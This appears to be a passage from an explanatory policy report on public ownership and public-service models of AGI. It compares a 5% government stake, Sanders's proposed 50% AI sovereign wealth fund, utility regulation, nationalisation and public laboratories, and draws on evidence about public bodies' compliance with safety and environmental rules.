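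The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a closer comparison for limits on research than any missile treaty. Biological weapons research can take place in ordinary-looking laboratories, and much of it resembles medical research. The convention has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

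## What forms could public ownership of AGI take?

Licences, bans and treaties restrict what developers may do but leave their companies in private hands. Some politicians and AI executives want the public to own part or all of these companies as well. They don't all mean the same thing by "public ownership", which can refer to a share of the profits, control over decisions, or a duty to serve everyone. A government can have any one of these without the other two.

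In 2025 the US government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, which Tom's Hardware treats as a precedent for AI companies. The government gains if Intel's shares rise, but it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel the same year, the government instead received a "golden share", which pays no dividend but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. Private shareholders own many American electricity companies outright, choose their managers and keep the profits, but the companies must supply every household in their area that pays its bills.

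### What would make AGI a public service

Public-service AGI would be AGI that the state owns or commissions and must offer to everyone on equal terms. The phrase has no settled legal meaning, but French law has well-developed rules on the duties of public services to their users. In the 1930s the jurist Louis Rolland set out the principles of continuity, equality and adaptation, which French lawyers still use.

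Continuity means the service must not stop without good reason. OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and restored it for paying customers within days because so many users complained. A public operator would probably have had to give notice and make sure that a clinic relying on the old model had a working replacement.

The duty of equality requires the operator to give people in the same position the same service on the same terms. The operator could still charge a bank more than a pensioner, or answer questions from a licensed virologist that it would refuse to answer for others, if the difference between the users was relevant to the service. It could not give the ruling party a better model than it gave the opposition.

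Adaptation means changing the service as needs and technology change, for example by adding a language or replacing an outdated model. This can conflict with continuity, so a statute would have to specify how long the operator must support an old model.

None of these duties requires state ownership. Private companies supply water to many French towns under contracts with the local authorities, and they owe their customers all three duties. A state-owned laboratory that worked only for the army would not provide a public service in this sense.

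| Form | Who owns it | Who decides | Who pays | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small public stake | Mostly private shareholders | The company's managers | Existing shareholders, who give up part of their stake | Customers the company accepts |
| Sanders's fund | Half public, half private | The board, with the fund holding half the votes | Existing shareholders | Customers the company accepts |
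| Regulated utility | Private shareholders | Managers, within a regulator's limits | Customers | Everyone who pays the regulated price |
| Full nationalisation | The state | Ministers or a public board | Taxpayers, if the owners get compensation | Whoever the state chooses |
| Public laboratory | The state or public universities | The laboratory's managers | Taxpayers | Anyone, if it publishes its models |
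| Single national project | Usually the state | The government | Taxpayers | Whoever the government chooses |
| Single international project | The member states | A council of members | The member states | Whoever the treaty specifies |

### The 5% stake

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government a 5% stake. Axios described the talks as very preliminary in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). TechSpot reported that Altman and other executives had suggested that every leading American AI company contribute 5% of its shares to a fund. Their model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part.

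OpenAI outlined a public wealth fund in April, and Altman was privately pitching officials on a government stake before Sanders proposed a much larger one on 2 June, according to Fortune (2026). Trump liked the idea, telling reporters it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", and the stakes under discussion ranged from 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). The government would also need somewhere to hold the shares. Trump ordered officials in February 2025 to plan a national wealth fund, but none existed by June 2026, according to The Center Square.

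A 5% stake in OpenAI would by itself give the public some money, but no say in what the company builds and no right to use it. However, control can depend on more than the size of a stake. OpenAI's non-profit foundation owned only about a quarter of the company after its restructuring in 2025, yet it appoints the whole board. The government could negotiate a similar right, or a veto like the one it has at US Steel, along with a stake of any size.

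### Sanders's 50% fund

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate as S. 4825 on 18 June. BillTrack50 lists him as the only sponsor and shows no action since the bill was referred to the Finance Committee that day. Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse in January if it hasn't passed, and Trump could veto a new version.

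The bill imposes a tax that companies pay in shares. Under the text on Sanders's U.S. Senate website, each covered company must issue enough new shares to give the fund half of the total. If Harwood is worth $400 billion and has a billion shares, it issues another billion to the fund, and the value of each share falls from $400 to $200. Harwood spends no cash, so it can still buy chips, and its existing shareholders bear the whole $200 billion cost.

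Although Sanders calls this a one-time tax, whenever a company later issues shares to investors or employees, it must give the fund an equal number. Suppose Harwood raises $10 billion from new investors, which makes it worth $410 billion. The fund's half is now worth $205 billion and the new investors hold $10 billion, which leaves the earlier private shareholders with $195 billion, $5 billion less than before. In effect, they give the fund 50 cents for every dollar Harwood raises. The rule stops companies from diluting the public's stake, but it would be a heavy burden on an industry that pays for its data centres partly by selling shares.

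The fund would receive half of every class of shares, so founders could not keep control through a special class with extra votes. With half the votes, the fund could block any proposal that needs a majority. It could usually pass its own proposals too, because some private shareholders never vote. The bill also requires the fund to take as many board seats as its shares allow.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast these votes and publish them every quarter. The president would choose the members from lists provided by House and Senate leaders, with no more than four from one party, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection is doubtful after *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill. The commission's lawyers could argue that voting shares is not an executive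 power, but that argument would be hard to defend for a body inside the Treasury that controlled half of the AI industry.

The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of other shareholders. But the commission may not use its votes in a way that coordinates how rival companies compete. The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, doubts that anyone could enforce this rule when directors at every company have the same goals. The rule could also defeat one of Sanders's aims, which is to let the public slow AI down. If the fund's directors at five companies all voted to delay a dangerous kind of training, a court might well call that coordination.

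The bill covers much more than AGI. It applies to any company that earns more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. A manufacturer of self-driving tractors could therefore lose half of its robotics business. Because the threshold is based on revenue, a laboratory that sells nothing would be exempt even if it were close to building AGI.

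AI companies would have 90 days to separate their AI work from their other businesses, so Google would have to split its AI models from its search engine. By comparison, the telephone company AT&T took about two years to break itself up in the 1980s. A business in another field could not own any part of an AI company, which would apparently force Microsoft to give up its shares in OpenAI.

Some analysts told The Center Square that the tax would drive companies abroad. The bill would generally treat a company that moved as American if its old shareholders still owned more than half of it, but it could not stop an engineer from founding a new company in another country.

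Shareholders would certainly sue. The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. That is presumably why the drafters called their tax an excise tax on AI activity. But a court might decide that it is really a tax on property, or a taking that requires compensation.

### How much would each person get?

The table divides several possible stakes among 340 million US residents. It assumes the fund pays out 4% of its value each year, a common rate for endowments. The two valuations of OpenAI are its March 2026 valuation and the one it was reportedly seeking in September.

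| Public stake | Value | Value per resident | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 50% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $426 billion | $1,250 | $50 |
| 50% of OpenAI at $1.4 trillion | $700 billion | $2,060 | $82 |
| Sanders's whole fund, by his estimate | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $820 |

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office promises more than $1,000 a person because the bill allows the fund to pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion. OpenAI's shares would make up only 6% of the fund at the March valuation, so payments that large depend on taxing the whole industry, including the companies that make its hardware.

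The fund might also have trouble raising the cash for payouts. Fast-growing companies often pay no dividends, and the bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares. A company normally pays the same dividend on every share of a class, so the covered companies would have to pay out $700 billion to give the fund $350 billion. The fund's directors would often have to choose between larger payments to the public and more spending on research, chips or safety. Congress would also have to approve the payments, and could spend the money on housing or health care instead.

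Alaska's dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to figures in the bill. The amount varies partly because the state's legislature sets it. But Alaska's fund owns shares, bonds and property around the world, and the value of a fund that held only AI companies would rise and fall much more. The public would bear half of any fall, which would affect people who had come to rely on the payments. Sanders's office states that if these companies lose value, they "would bear the losses, not the federal government", and the government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the shares it held for the public would still be worth less.

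### Regulation as a utility

A government could leave ownership alone and regulate AGI like electricity. American states have controlled the prices of some private businesses since *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), in which the Supreme Court upheld limits on what grain warehouses could charge farmers. A regulator usually lets a utility collect

allowed revenue = running costs + permitted rate of return × capital invested

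If Harwood has running costs of $25 billion a year and has invested $100 billion in data centres, a regulator that permits a 10% return on that investment would let it collect $35 billion a year. It now collects $40 billion, so its prices would have to fall by an eighth. The regulator could also require it to accept every customer who pays. The public would get access and lower prices, but no share of the profits and no vote on what Harwood builds.

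This formula gives a utility a reason to overinvest, a well-known effect that Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962). The more capital the utility invests, the more profit it is allowed to earn. Another $20 billion of chips would raise Harwood's permitted profit by $2 billion a year, so it might buy more computing power than its customers need. That would be a perverse result for anyone who wants AI development to slow down.

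Price control makes most sense for a monopoly, but several companies now compete to sell frontier models. A utility's price review can also take most of a year, and a developer may replace the model before the review ends. A legislature could impose only the duty to serve and leave prices to competition, at least until one company pulled far ahead.

### Full nationalisation

Nationalisation would give the state the profits and the final decision, but access to the models would still depend on what ministers chose to do with them. The journalist Spencer Ackerman wrote about the idea in the news site Zeteo in October 2026. Hawley and Blumenthal's bipartisan bill, S. 2938, would require its testing programme to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization", according to the text published by the US Congress. Officials would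 only study the option and would get no power to take over a company.

If the US government nationalized AI companies, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay their owners fairly. Buying OpenAI at $1.4 trillion and Anthropic at $900 billion would cost $2.3 trillion, or about $6,800 for each US resident. The public would get valuable companies in return, but it would also bear the whole loss if AI stocks crashed.

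A government can take control of a company without buying it. In December 1917, President Wilson took over the American railways for the war. The government ran them and paid the owners rent based on their earlier profits, then handed them back in March 1920. A president would need a statute to do this to an AI company, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) that President Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority.

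Either method would give the state the company's chips and model weights, but not its staff, who could resign. A government department that paid ordinary federal salaries would probably lose many of the best researchers, so the state would need a separate government-owned company that could pay more.

### A public laboratory beside private ones

Switzerland already has a public AI model, Apertus. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. Taxpayers fund the institutions, and researchers decide how to train the model. Anyone can download its weights and code, and the team documented the training data so that others can reproduce it.

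The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, this took 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which would cost about $9 million at $2 per chip-hour. Larkfield's run would cost about $400 million. A small country can therefore afford a useful public model, but Apertus was behind the leading commercial models when it came out. A Swiss attempt to match Larkfield would need nearly 50 times as much computing power.

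Everyone has the same legal right to use Apertus, but not everyone has the hardware to run it. At two bytes per parameter, the larger version takes up 140 gigabytes, too much for an ordinary laptop's memory. Most people therefore need someone else to run it for them, and the licence doesn't oblige anyone to keep doing so. Apertus is a public model, but without a guaranteed service it doesn't meet Rolland's duty of continuity.

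A public AI laboratory could influence private ones even though it would have no authority over them. Franklin Roosevelt hoped public power stations would influence private power companies in this way, and called them a "yardstick" that would show people what electricity ought to cost. A public laboratory could likewise show people what AI ought to cost. It would also give the government some experts who don't work for the companies it regulates.

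### A single project

Some proposals would put all frontier development into one project, usually modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The US government owned the plants and the bombs, but private companies did much of the work. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant for its costs plus one dollar. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme to reach AGI. It proposed long-term contracts for private AI companies, so a national project need not involve public ownership. The contracts would have to specify who kept the model weights and the profits.

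*Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes an international form of public ownership, in which a consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI and its members would share the benefits. Miotti now runs ControlAI, whose British bill would ban building superintelligence.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is an example of how such a body could divide costs and votes. Its members pay roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on its council. But its yearly budget is only about $1.5 billion, and Larkfield's 100,000 chips alone would cost twice that at $30,000 each. CERN also publishes its results, while an AGI project might have to keep its model's weights secret. Its members would then need to agree on who could use the model. The country that hosted the computers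 would have an advantage over the other members, because its police or army could seize them, even in breach of the treaty.

### Would a ban apply to the state?

A publicly owned laboratory could still build superintelligence if the ban covered only private companies. In Britain, an act of Parliament does not bind the Crown, which includes government departments, unless its wording or purpose makes clear that it does. The Supreme Court held in 2017 that England's ban on smoking in enclosed public places did not bind the Crown and so did not apply in state prisons. ControlAI's May draft expressly binds the Crown to both the ban on superintelligence and the rules on precursors. Under that draft, a nationalised Larkfield could not build superintelligence or let AI systems run its research.

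In the United States, it is less clear whether the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar would bind federal agencies such as the Pentagon. They state that "no person or entity" may develop superintelligence, both in the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders and in the later press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted. American courts presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). "Entity" is broader and might include federal agencies, but a statute this important should name them expressly. It should also provide a way to enforce the ban against them, since a court cannot dissolve the Pentagon and the Justice Department would be reluctant to prosecute it.

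Sanders's two bills would also conflict. If his ban and pause reduced the value of the covered companies by a fifth, his fund would lose $1.4 trillion, or about $4,100 for each resident, which would give Congress a financial reason to weaken the ban.

A law that banned only private development of AGI would create a state monopoly, like the one Congress created for nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the sole owner of the material used in bombs and reactors, and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. Private companies could work only as its contractors. In 1954, Congress ended part of this monopoly by allowing private companies to own reactors under licence.

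## Would AGI run as a public service be safer or fairer?

State ownership would not by itself make an AGI safer, because engineers would probably train it in much the same way whoever owned it. Ownership would affect who decides whether to release or stop a model, and who benefits from it. Supporters of public control expect a government to use that power better than shareholders do, and opponents expect it to do much worse.

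### The case for public control

One argument that public ownership would make AGI safer is that it could reduce the competitive pressure to cut testing short. If Harwood spends six extra months testing a model, it may lose customers to a rival that tests less. A public laboratory that did all frontier development would have no rival, which is one attraction of the single international consortium that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023. Smaller forms of public ownership would not end the competition. Private companies would keep competing alongside a public laboratory, and Sanders's fund might break its own rules if it told them all to slow down.

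Public bodies can also rush without commercial pressure. In January 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger even though a contractor's engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, and all seven astronauts died. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that NASA had been straining to reach 24 flights a year. A public laboratory could face similar pressure from a president who had promised to build AGI before China.

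Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI companies cannot protect their most powerful models from foreign intelligence services without government help. Governments have far more experience of counter-espionage than start-ups, but they lose secrets too. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that it had apparently taken from the US National Security Agency, and attackers soon used one to disrupt hospitals across England. A single national project would also put the most valuable model weights in one place.

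Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker, of the progressive Roosevelt Institute, care more about democracy. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), they point out that voters don't elect OpenAI's board and can't decide whether a chatbot should put accuracy above keeping people engaged, or whether a data centre runs on gas or wind. They argue that officials with shareholder votes and board seats could change such policies from the inside, and faster than a grant programme or an antitrust case could. Their example is US Steel, which they say the Trump administration forced to reopen a plant in Illinois within months of gaining partial control.

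They treat the money as a fairly small part of the case. AI may be a bubble, and even at current valuations they expect Sanders's fund to receive only tens of billions of dollars a year in dividends. At $50 billion, each US resident would get about $150, roughly a seventh of what Sanders's office promises.

The democratic argument is weakened by the fact that voters would not elect the company's board under Sanders's bill either. They would elect a president, who would appoint the commission that voted the shares. Presidential elections are also about taxes, wages and wars, so a president could ignore public opinion on AI and still win. Wilkins and Tucker want Congress to oversee how the government votes its shares, but this would help only when Congress was willing to oppose the president.

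### The case against

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked Sanders's plan in a post on X on 5 June 2026 (quoted in Ma (2026), *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Sacks wrote that he could "almost support" the plan as a punishment for AI executives who had frightened the public with predictions of mass unemployment. But he warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. He wrote that a government AI "will curate reality", meaning that officials could use it to rewrite history, watch Americans and make public benefits depend on approved behaviour. Sacks expected the victims to be conservatives, but a progressive could make the same argument about an AI controlled by Trump.

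Sacks has a strong point about surveillance. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and political opinions. Police normally have to ask a private company for those conversations, and the company can object in court, but a state that ran the service would already hold them.

American law would give people protections against censorship by a public AGI operator that they don't have against a private one. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), an artist sued the railway company Amtrak for refusing his political billboard. The Supreme Court held that Amtrak must respect free speech, because Congress had created it by a special law for public purposes and the government had permanent power to appoint most of its directors. A state AGI corporation would probably meet that test, but a private company in which a public fund held half the shares probably would not.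 Sanders's plan could therefore give officials great influence over a chatbot without giving its users constitutional rights against the company that runs it.

Evidence on media ownership supports the fear of censorship. *Who Owns the Media?* (Simeon Djankov, Caralee McLiesh and colleagues, 2003) compared 97 countries and found that those with more government ownership of the media tended to have less press freedom. The comparison doesn't show that government ownership causes censorship, since authoritarian governments both censor the press and buy television stations. The BBC is publicly owned and often criticises ministers, which suggests that the rules protecting editors matter at least as much as ownership.

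In an essay for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer objects to nationalisation on the grounds of incentives. He rejects both "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns the companies outright, and "soft" nationalisation, in which it takes a stake or a share of the profits. In both cases, he argues, officials' choices would replace the market's. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

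*The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), an economics paper by Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, compares private contractors with public employees for work that no contract can fully describe. A private contractor keeps the savings from cutting costs, so it tries harder to find improvements but also cuts quality where the contract doesn't forbid it. Public provision is therefore better when such cuts would do serious harm and new ideas matter little. With AGI, a cut in safety testing could be disastrous, but new ideas also matter a great deal. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether AGI should be publicly run, though it suggests that the case for the state running safety tests is stronger than the case for it running the research.

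Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, expects a corrupt bargain. In his article for the site, *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), he describes the proposed 5% stake in OpenAI as Trump "demanding a cut" in return for not attacking the company. Wilkins and Tucker accept that a government might use its board seats to enrich the president's family, but they think better rules can prevent this. Masnick doubts that the people now in charge want such rules.

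### Do public bodies obey the law?

A government that owned an AGI laboratory would also have to make it obey safety rules. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared how well public and private facilities in the United States obey environmental law. They studied about 4,100 power plants and hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. They controlled for differences such as size, past violations and local poverty.

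| | Public compared with private | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking any clean-air rule in a year | 9% more often | Yes |
| Serious clean-air violations | 20% more often | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| A fine after a clean-air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
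| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Public bodies broke the rules more often on all four measures. The evidence that regulators treat them more gently is weaker, because only the difference in fines is statistically significant. The differences are also small in absolute terms, with a gap of about one percentage point a year for serious clean-air violations. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution, not just power plants and hospitals, the gap in compliance was no longer statistically significant.

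They attribute the pattern to politics. A private water company can usually pass the cost of new filters on to its customers, but a city must persuade politicians to raise water prices. Fines are also a weak threat against public bodies, because taxpayers pay them, and a regulator can't put the Navy out of business. Public bodies can also appeal to their political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, then got Congress to exempt the dam from the law.

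Public-service AGI would pose a serious enforcement problem. If a court fined a federal laboratory $1 billion, the money would move from one government account to another. Penalties would have to fall on the managers personally, or the regulator would need the power to stop the work.

The study is still indirect evidence about AGI. Ownership was not randomly assigned, and most of the public bodies were local rather than national laboratories. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that Konisky warned against treating the findings as a simple argument for privatisation, which can reduce accountability. He suggested giving public agencies more help and stronger incentives to comply.

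### Nuclear plants after deregulation

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested whether nuclear plants become more dangerous once they have to compete, as people who think that profit makes companies careless might expect. From the late 1990s, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent companies, which sold electricity at market prices. Hausman compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at reactors that were not sold, which removes the effect of anything that made all plants safer at the same time.

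The sold plants had fewer unplanned power changes, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but safety evidently did not decline sharply. The plants also produced more electricity. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) linked deregulation and mergers to a 10% improvement in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time shut down.

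These studies mainly test what happens when a company loses its guaranteed prices. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers had little reason to avoid a shutdown, whereas an independent company lost profits every day a reactor stood idle. Most of the sellers were private companies too, so the studies don't compare state ownership with private ownership. The result is therefore more a warning about regulating AGI as a utility than about nationalising it.

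Hausman (2014) also stresses that her explanation depends on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner might keep a faulty reactor running to earn more. AI companies have no such regulator today. Her data include no catastrophes, so she has to assume that fewer small problems mean a lower risk of a large one.

### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

American nuclear policy is a closer comparison for a state that regulates its own project. After 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage companies to build reactors and decide whether those reactors were safe. An official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes this as a "statutory conflict of interest". At public hearings in 1972, some of the Atomic Energy Commission's own experts doubted that emergency cooling systems would work, and critics accused the agency of suppressing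 such doubts.

In June 1974 the Senate Committee on Government Operations (1974) recommended splitting the commission, partly because of growing criticism that regulating the industry conflicted with promoting it. Congress also wanted to put energy research under one agency during the oil crisis. That October, it abolished the commission through the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, giving licensing to the NRC, and research and weapons production to a new Energy Research and Development Administration. Both agencies opened on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), and the research agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

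The split did not change attitudes immediately, since many of the regulator's staff had worked for the old commission. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the NRC.

Congress also left most nuclear weapons plants outside the NRC's control, so the department that ran them largely regulated its own safety. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a government-owned plant in Colorado that made plutonium parts for bombs. The contractor running it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. The military would probably seek the same exemption for an AGI project, and secrecy would make the project's mistakes even harder to find.

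### When the government profits from AI

Separating the regulator from the laboratory doesn't remove the government's financial interest. Suppose a regulator wants to withdraw a Harwood model, which would cost the company $10 billion in profit. The federal government already has an interest in the decision, because it takes 21% of company profits in tax. If it also owns a share s of Harwood, its share of each dollar of profit is

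0.21 + 0.79 × s

Without a stake, the government would lose $2.1 billion by withdrawing the model. With a 5% stake it would lose about $2.5 billion, and with a 50% stake about $6 billion. These figures assume that Harwood pays the full tax rate and that its profits eventually reach shareholders. A 5% stake therefore hardly changes the conflict of interest, while Sanders's 50% stake would nearly triple it.

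Supporters can reply that a government also answers to the people a model harms, because they vote, whereas a private owner can often ignore them. This advantage is real, but it may be weaker when the profit arrives in this year's budget and the harm comes after the next election.

The American tobacco settlement shows how such income can influence officials. In 1998 the largest cigarette companies agreed to make yearly payments to the states that had sued them. In 2003 an Illinois judge required Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond to appeal a separate case, and the company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. More than 30 states then asked the court to lower the bond.

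Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, warns that a state that owns shares in AI companies may investigate them less or hesitate to break them up. AI companies might want the state to own shares, since giving away 5% could be cheaper than losing an antitrust case. He would put the shares in a separate fund, keep them away from any ministry that regulates or buys AI, and limit or suspend their voting rights.

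Norway's oil fund already works partly like this. The finance ministry sets its general instructions, and the central bank manages it. The fund invests only abroad, so Norwegian officials seldom regulate the companies it owns shares in. It may hold no more than 10% of the votes in a listed company, so it can't control any of them. Politics still affects the fund. As Wilkins and Tucker note, it uses its votes to limit executives' pay, and the government has told it to push more than 7,000 companies towards net-zero emissions by 2050. But that instruction applies to the whole portfolio, so ministers can't easily use it to punish one company.

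Sanders's fund could not copy the most useful part of this arrangement, because it would own 50% stakes in companies that its own government regulates. Even Norway has faced this conflict. In November 2025 its parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while it reviewed the rules, after the government warned that the rules might force Norway's fund to sell its shares in some of the largest technology companies.

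### Access, money or a vote?

A public AGI could be fairer without being safer, or the reverse. Its fairness depends on what people get from it, which could be use of the system, a share of the profits or a say in decisions.

Which of these matters most depends largely on how AGI affects wages. If most people still live on their earnings, access probably matters more than a dividend of $150, because a good model could help them learn a trade or dispute a medical bill. A public operator could give every adult a free monthly allowance of use and sell the remaining capacity. If AGI replaces most workers, money matters more than access, because people without wages would still have to pay rent.

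A vote is worth less to any one person than access or a dividend, but it can protect both, since whoever controls the system can cut either. For most people, though, a legal right to equal service would probably protect them better than one vote among many millions. Anyone the operator refused to serve could go to court at once instead of waiting for an election.

The government can share in AI companies' profits without owning them. Suppose Larkfield spends $400 million on a training run that brings in $600 million, a gain of $200 million and a return of 50%. Under a 50% cash-flow tax, the state would refund half the cost ($200 million) and take half the revenue ($300 million). Larkfield would gain $100 million on its remaining $200 million outlay, still a 50% return, so the run would be as attractive as before. The public would gain the other $100 million. The economist E. Cary Brown explained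 this effect in 1948, and Norway now taxes oil companies in a similar way, at a combined rate of 78%.

Under this tax, the state would have to pay refunds years before it received any revenue. Companies could also shift profits on paper to low-tax countries, whereas shares in the parent company would give the state a claim on its profits everywhere. But Sanders's fund would take half of each company without paying half the cost of new projects, so it would discourage investment more than the tax would.

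Congress could also require equal access, and a licensing board could block dangerous models. Ownership mainly adds influence over decisions that lawmakers did not foresee, such as whether to drop a promising but risky line of research. Wilkins and Tucker want that influence, while Sacks fears it. If Congress suspended the fund's votes, as Kalash suggests, it would largely address Sacks's concern, but the stake would then be little more than a tax paid in shares.

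### Which safeguards answer which objection?

| Objection | Safeguard | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| The state regulates itself | A separate regulator that can stop the work and penalise managers | In the United States, both may answer to the president |
| The treasury profits from risky models | A ring-fenced fund outside the yearly budget | The fund still loses money when the regulator stops a model |
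| Officials favour their supporters or censor critics | Published access and content rules that users can enforce in court | Subtle bias is hard to prove |
| The state reads private conversations | A warrant for each request from police or ministers | Governments tend to claim emergencies |
| A party or industry captures the board | An elected or randomly selected oversight body | Its members depend on experts for information |
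| Public employees have weak incentives | Competition from private laboratories | The race continues |

A separate regulator is the most important of these for safety. The 1974 act required each successor agency to have adequate technical resources, and an AGI regulator would also need its own experts and computers. If it had to borrow them from the public laboratory, it would be legally independent but still rely on the organisation it oversees. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, this separation would be harder to maintain in the United States than in Norway or Britain.

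Elected and randomly selected overseers have different weaknesses. Most electricity customers in Nebraska buy their power from public utilities with elected boards, so voters there can remove directors over high prices or frequent power cuts. But few people follow such elections closely, and AI companies could pay for the campaigns of friendly candidates. Members of a randomly selected body need no campaign money and don't face re-election. In Ireland, 99 randomly chosen citizens began studying the country's abortion law in 2016 under an appointed chair. They recommended a change that voters approved in a 2018 referendum.

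A citizens' panel would be much better at deciding who should have priority when computing power is scarce than at judging whether a model can escape its operator's control. The regulator could decide whether a model is safe enough to run, and the panel could then approve the rules on access and content. The panel would need to choose some of its own expert witnesses, or the laboratory could control what the panel heard.

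The access rules would have to specify who gets priority, which requests the system refuses, what records it keeps and how a user can appeal. The operator should publish changes before they take effect, except when it has to close a dangerous loophole quickly. Outside testers could ask the system the same political questions every month and publish the answers, which would make it harder for a minister to change the answers quietly.

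Congress would have to write these safeguards into the law that creates the fund or laboratory. Once the treasury relied on the income and ministers on the system, both would have reasons to resist new limits.
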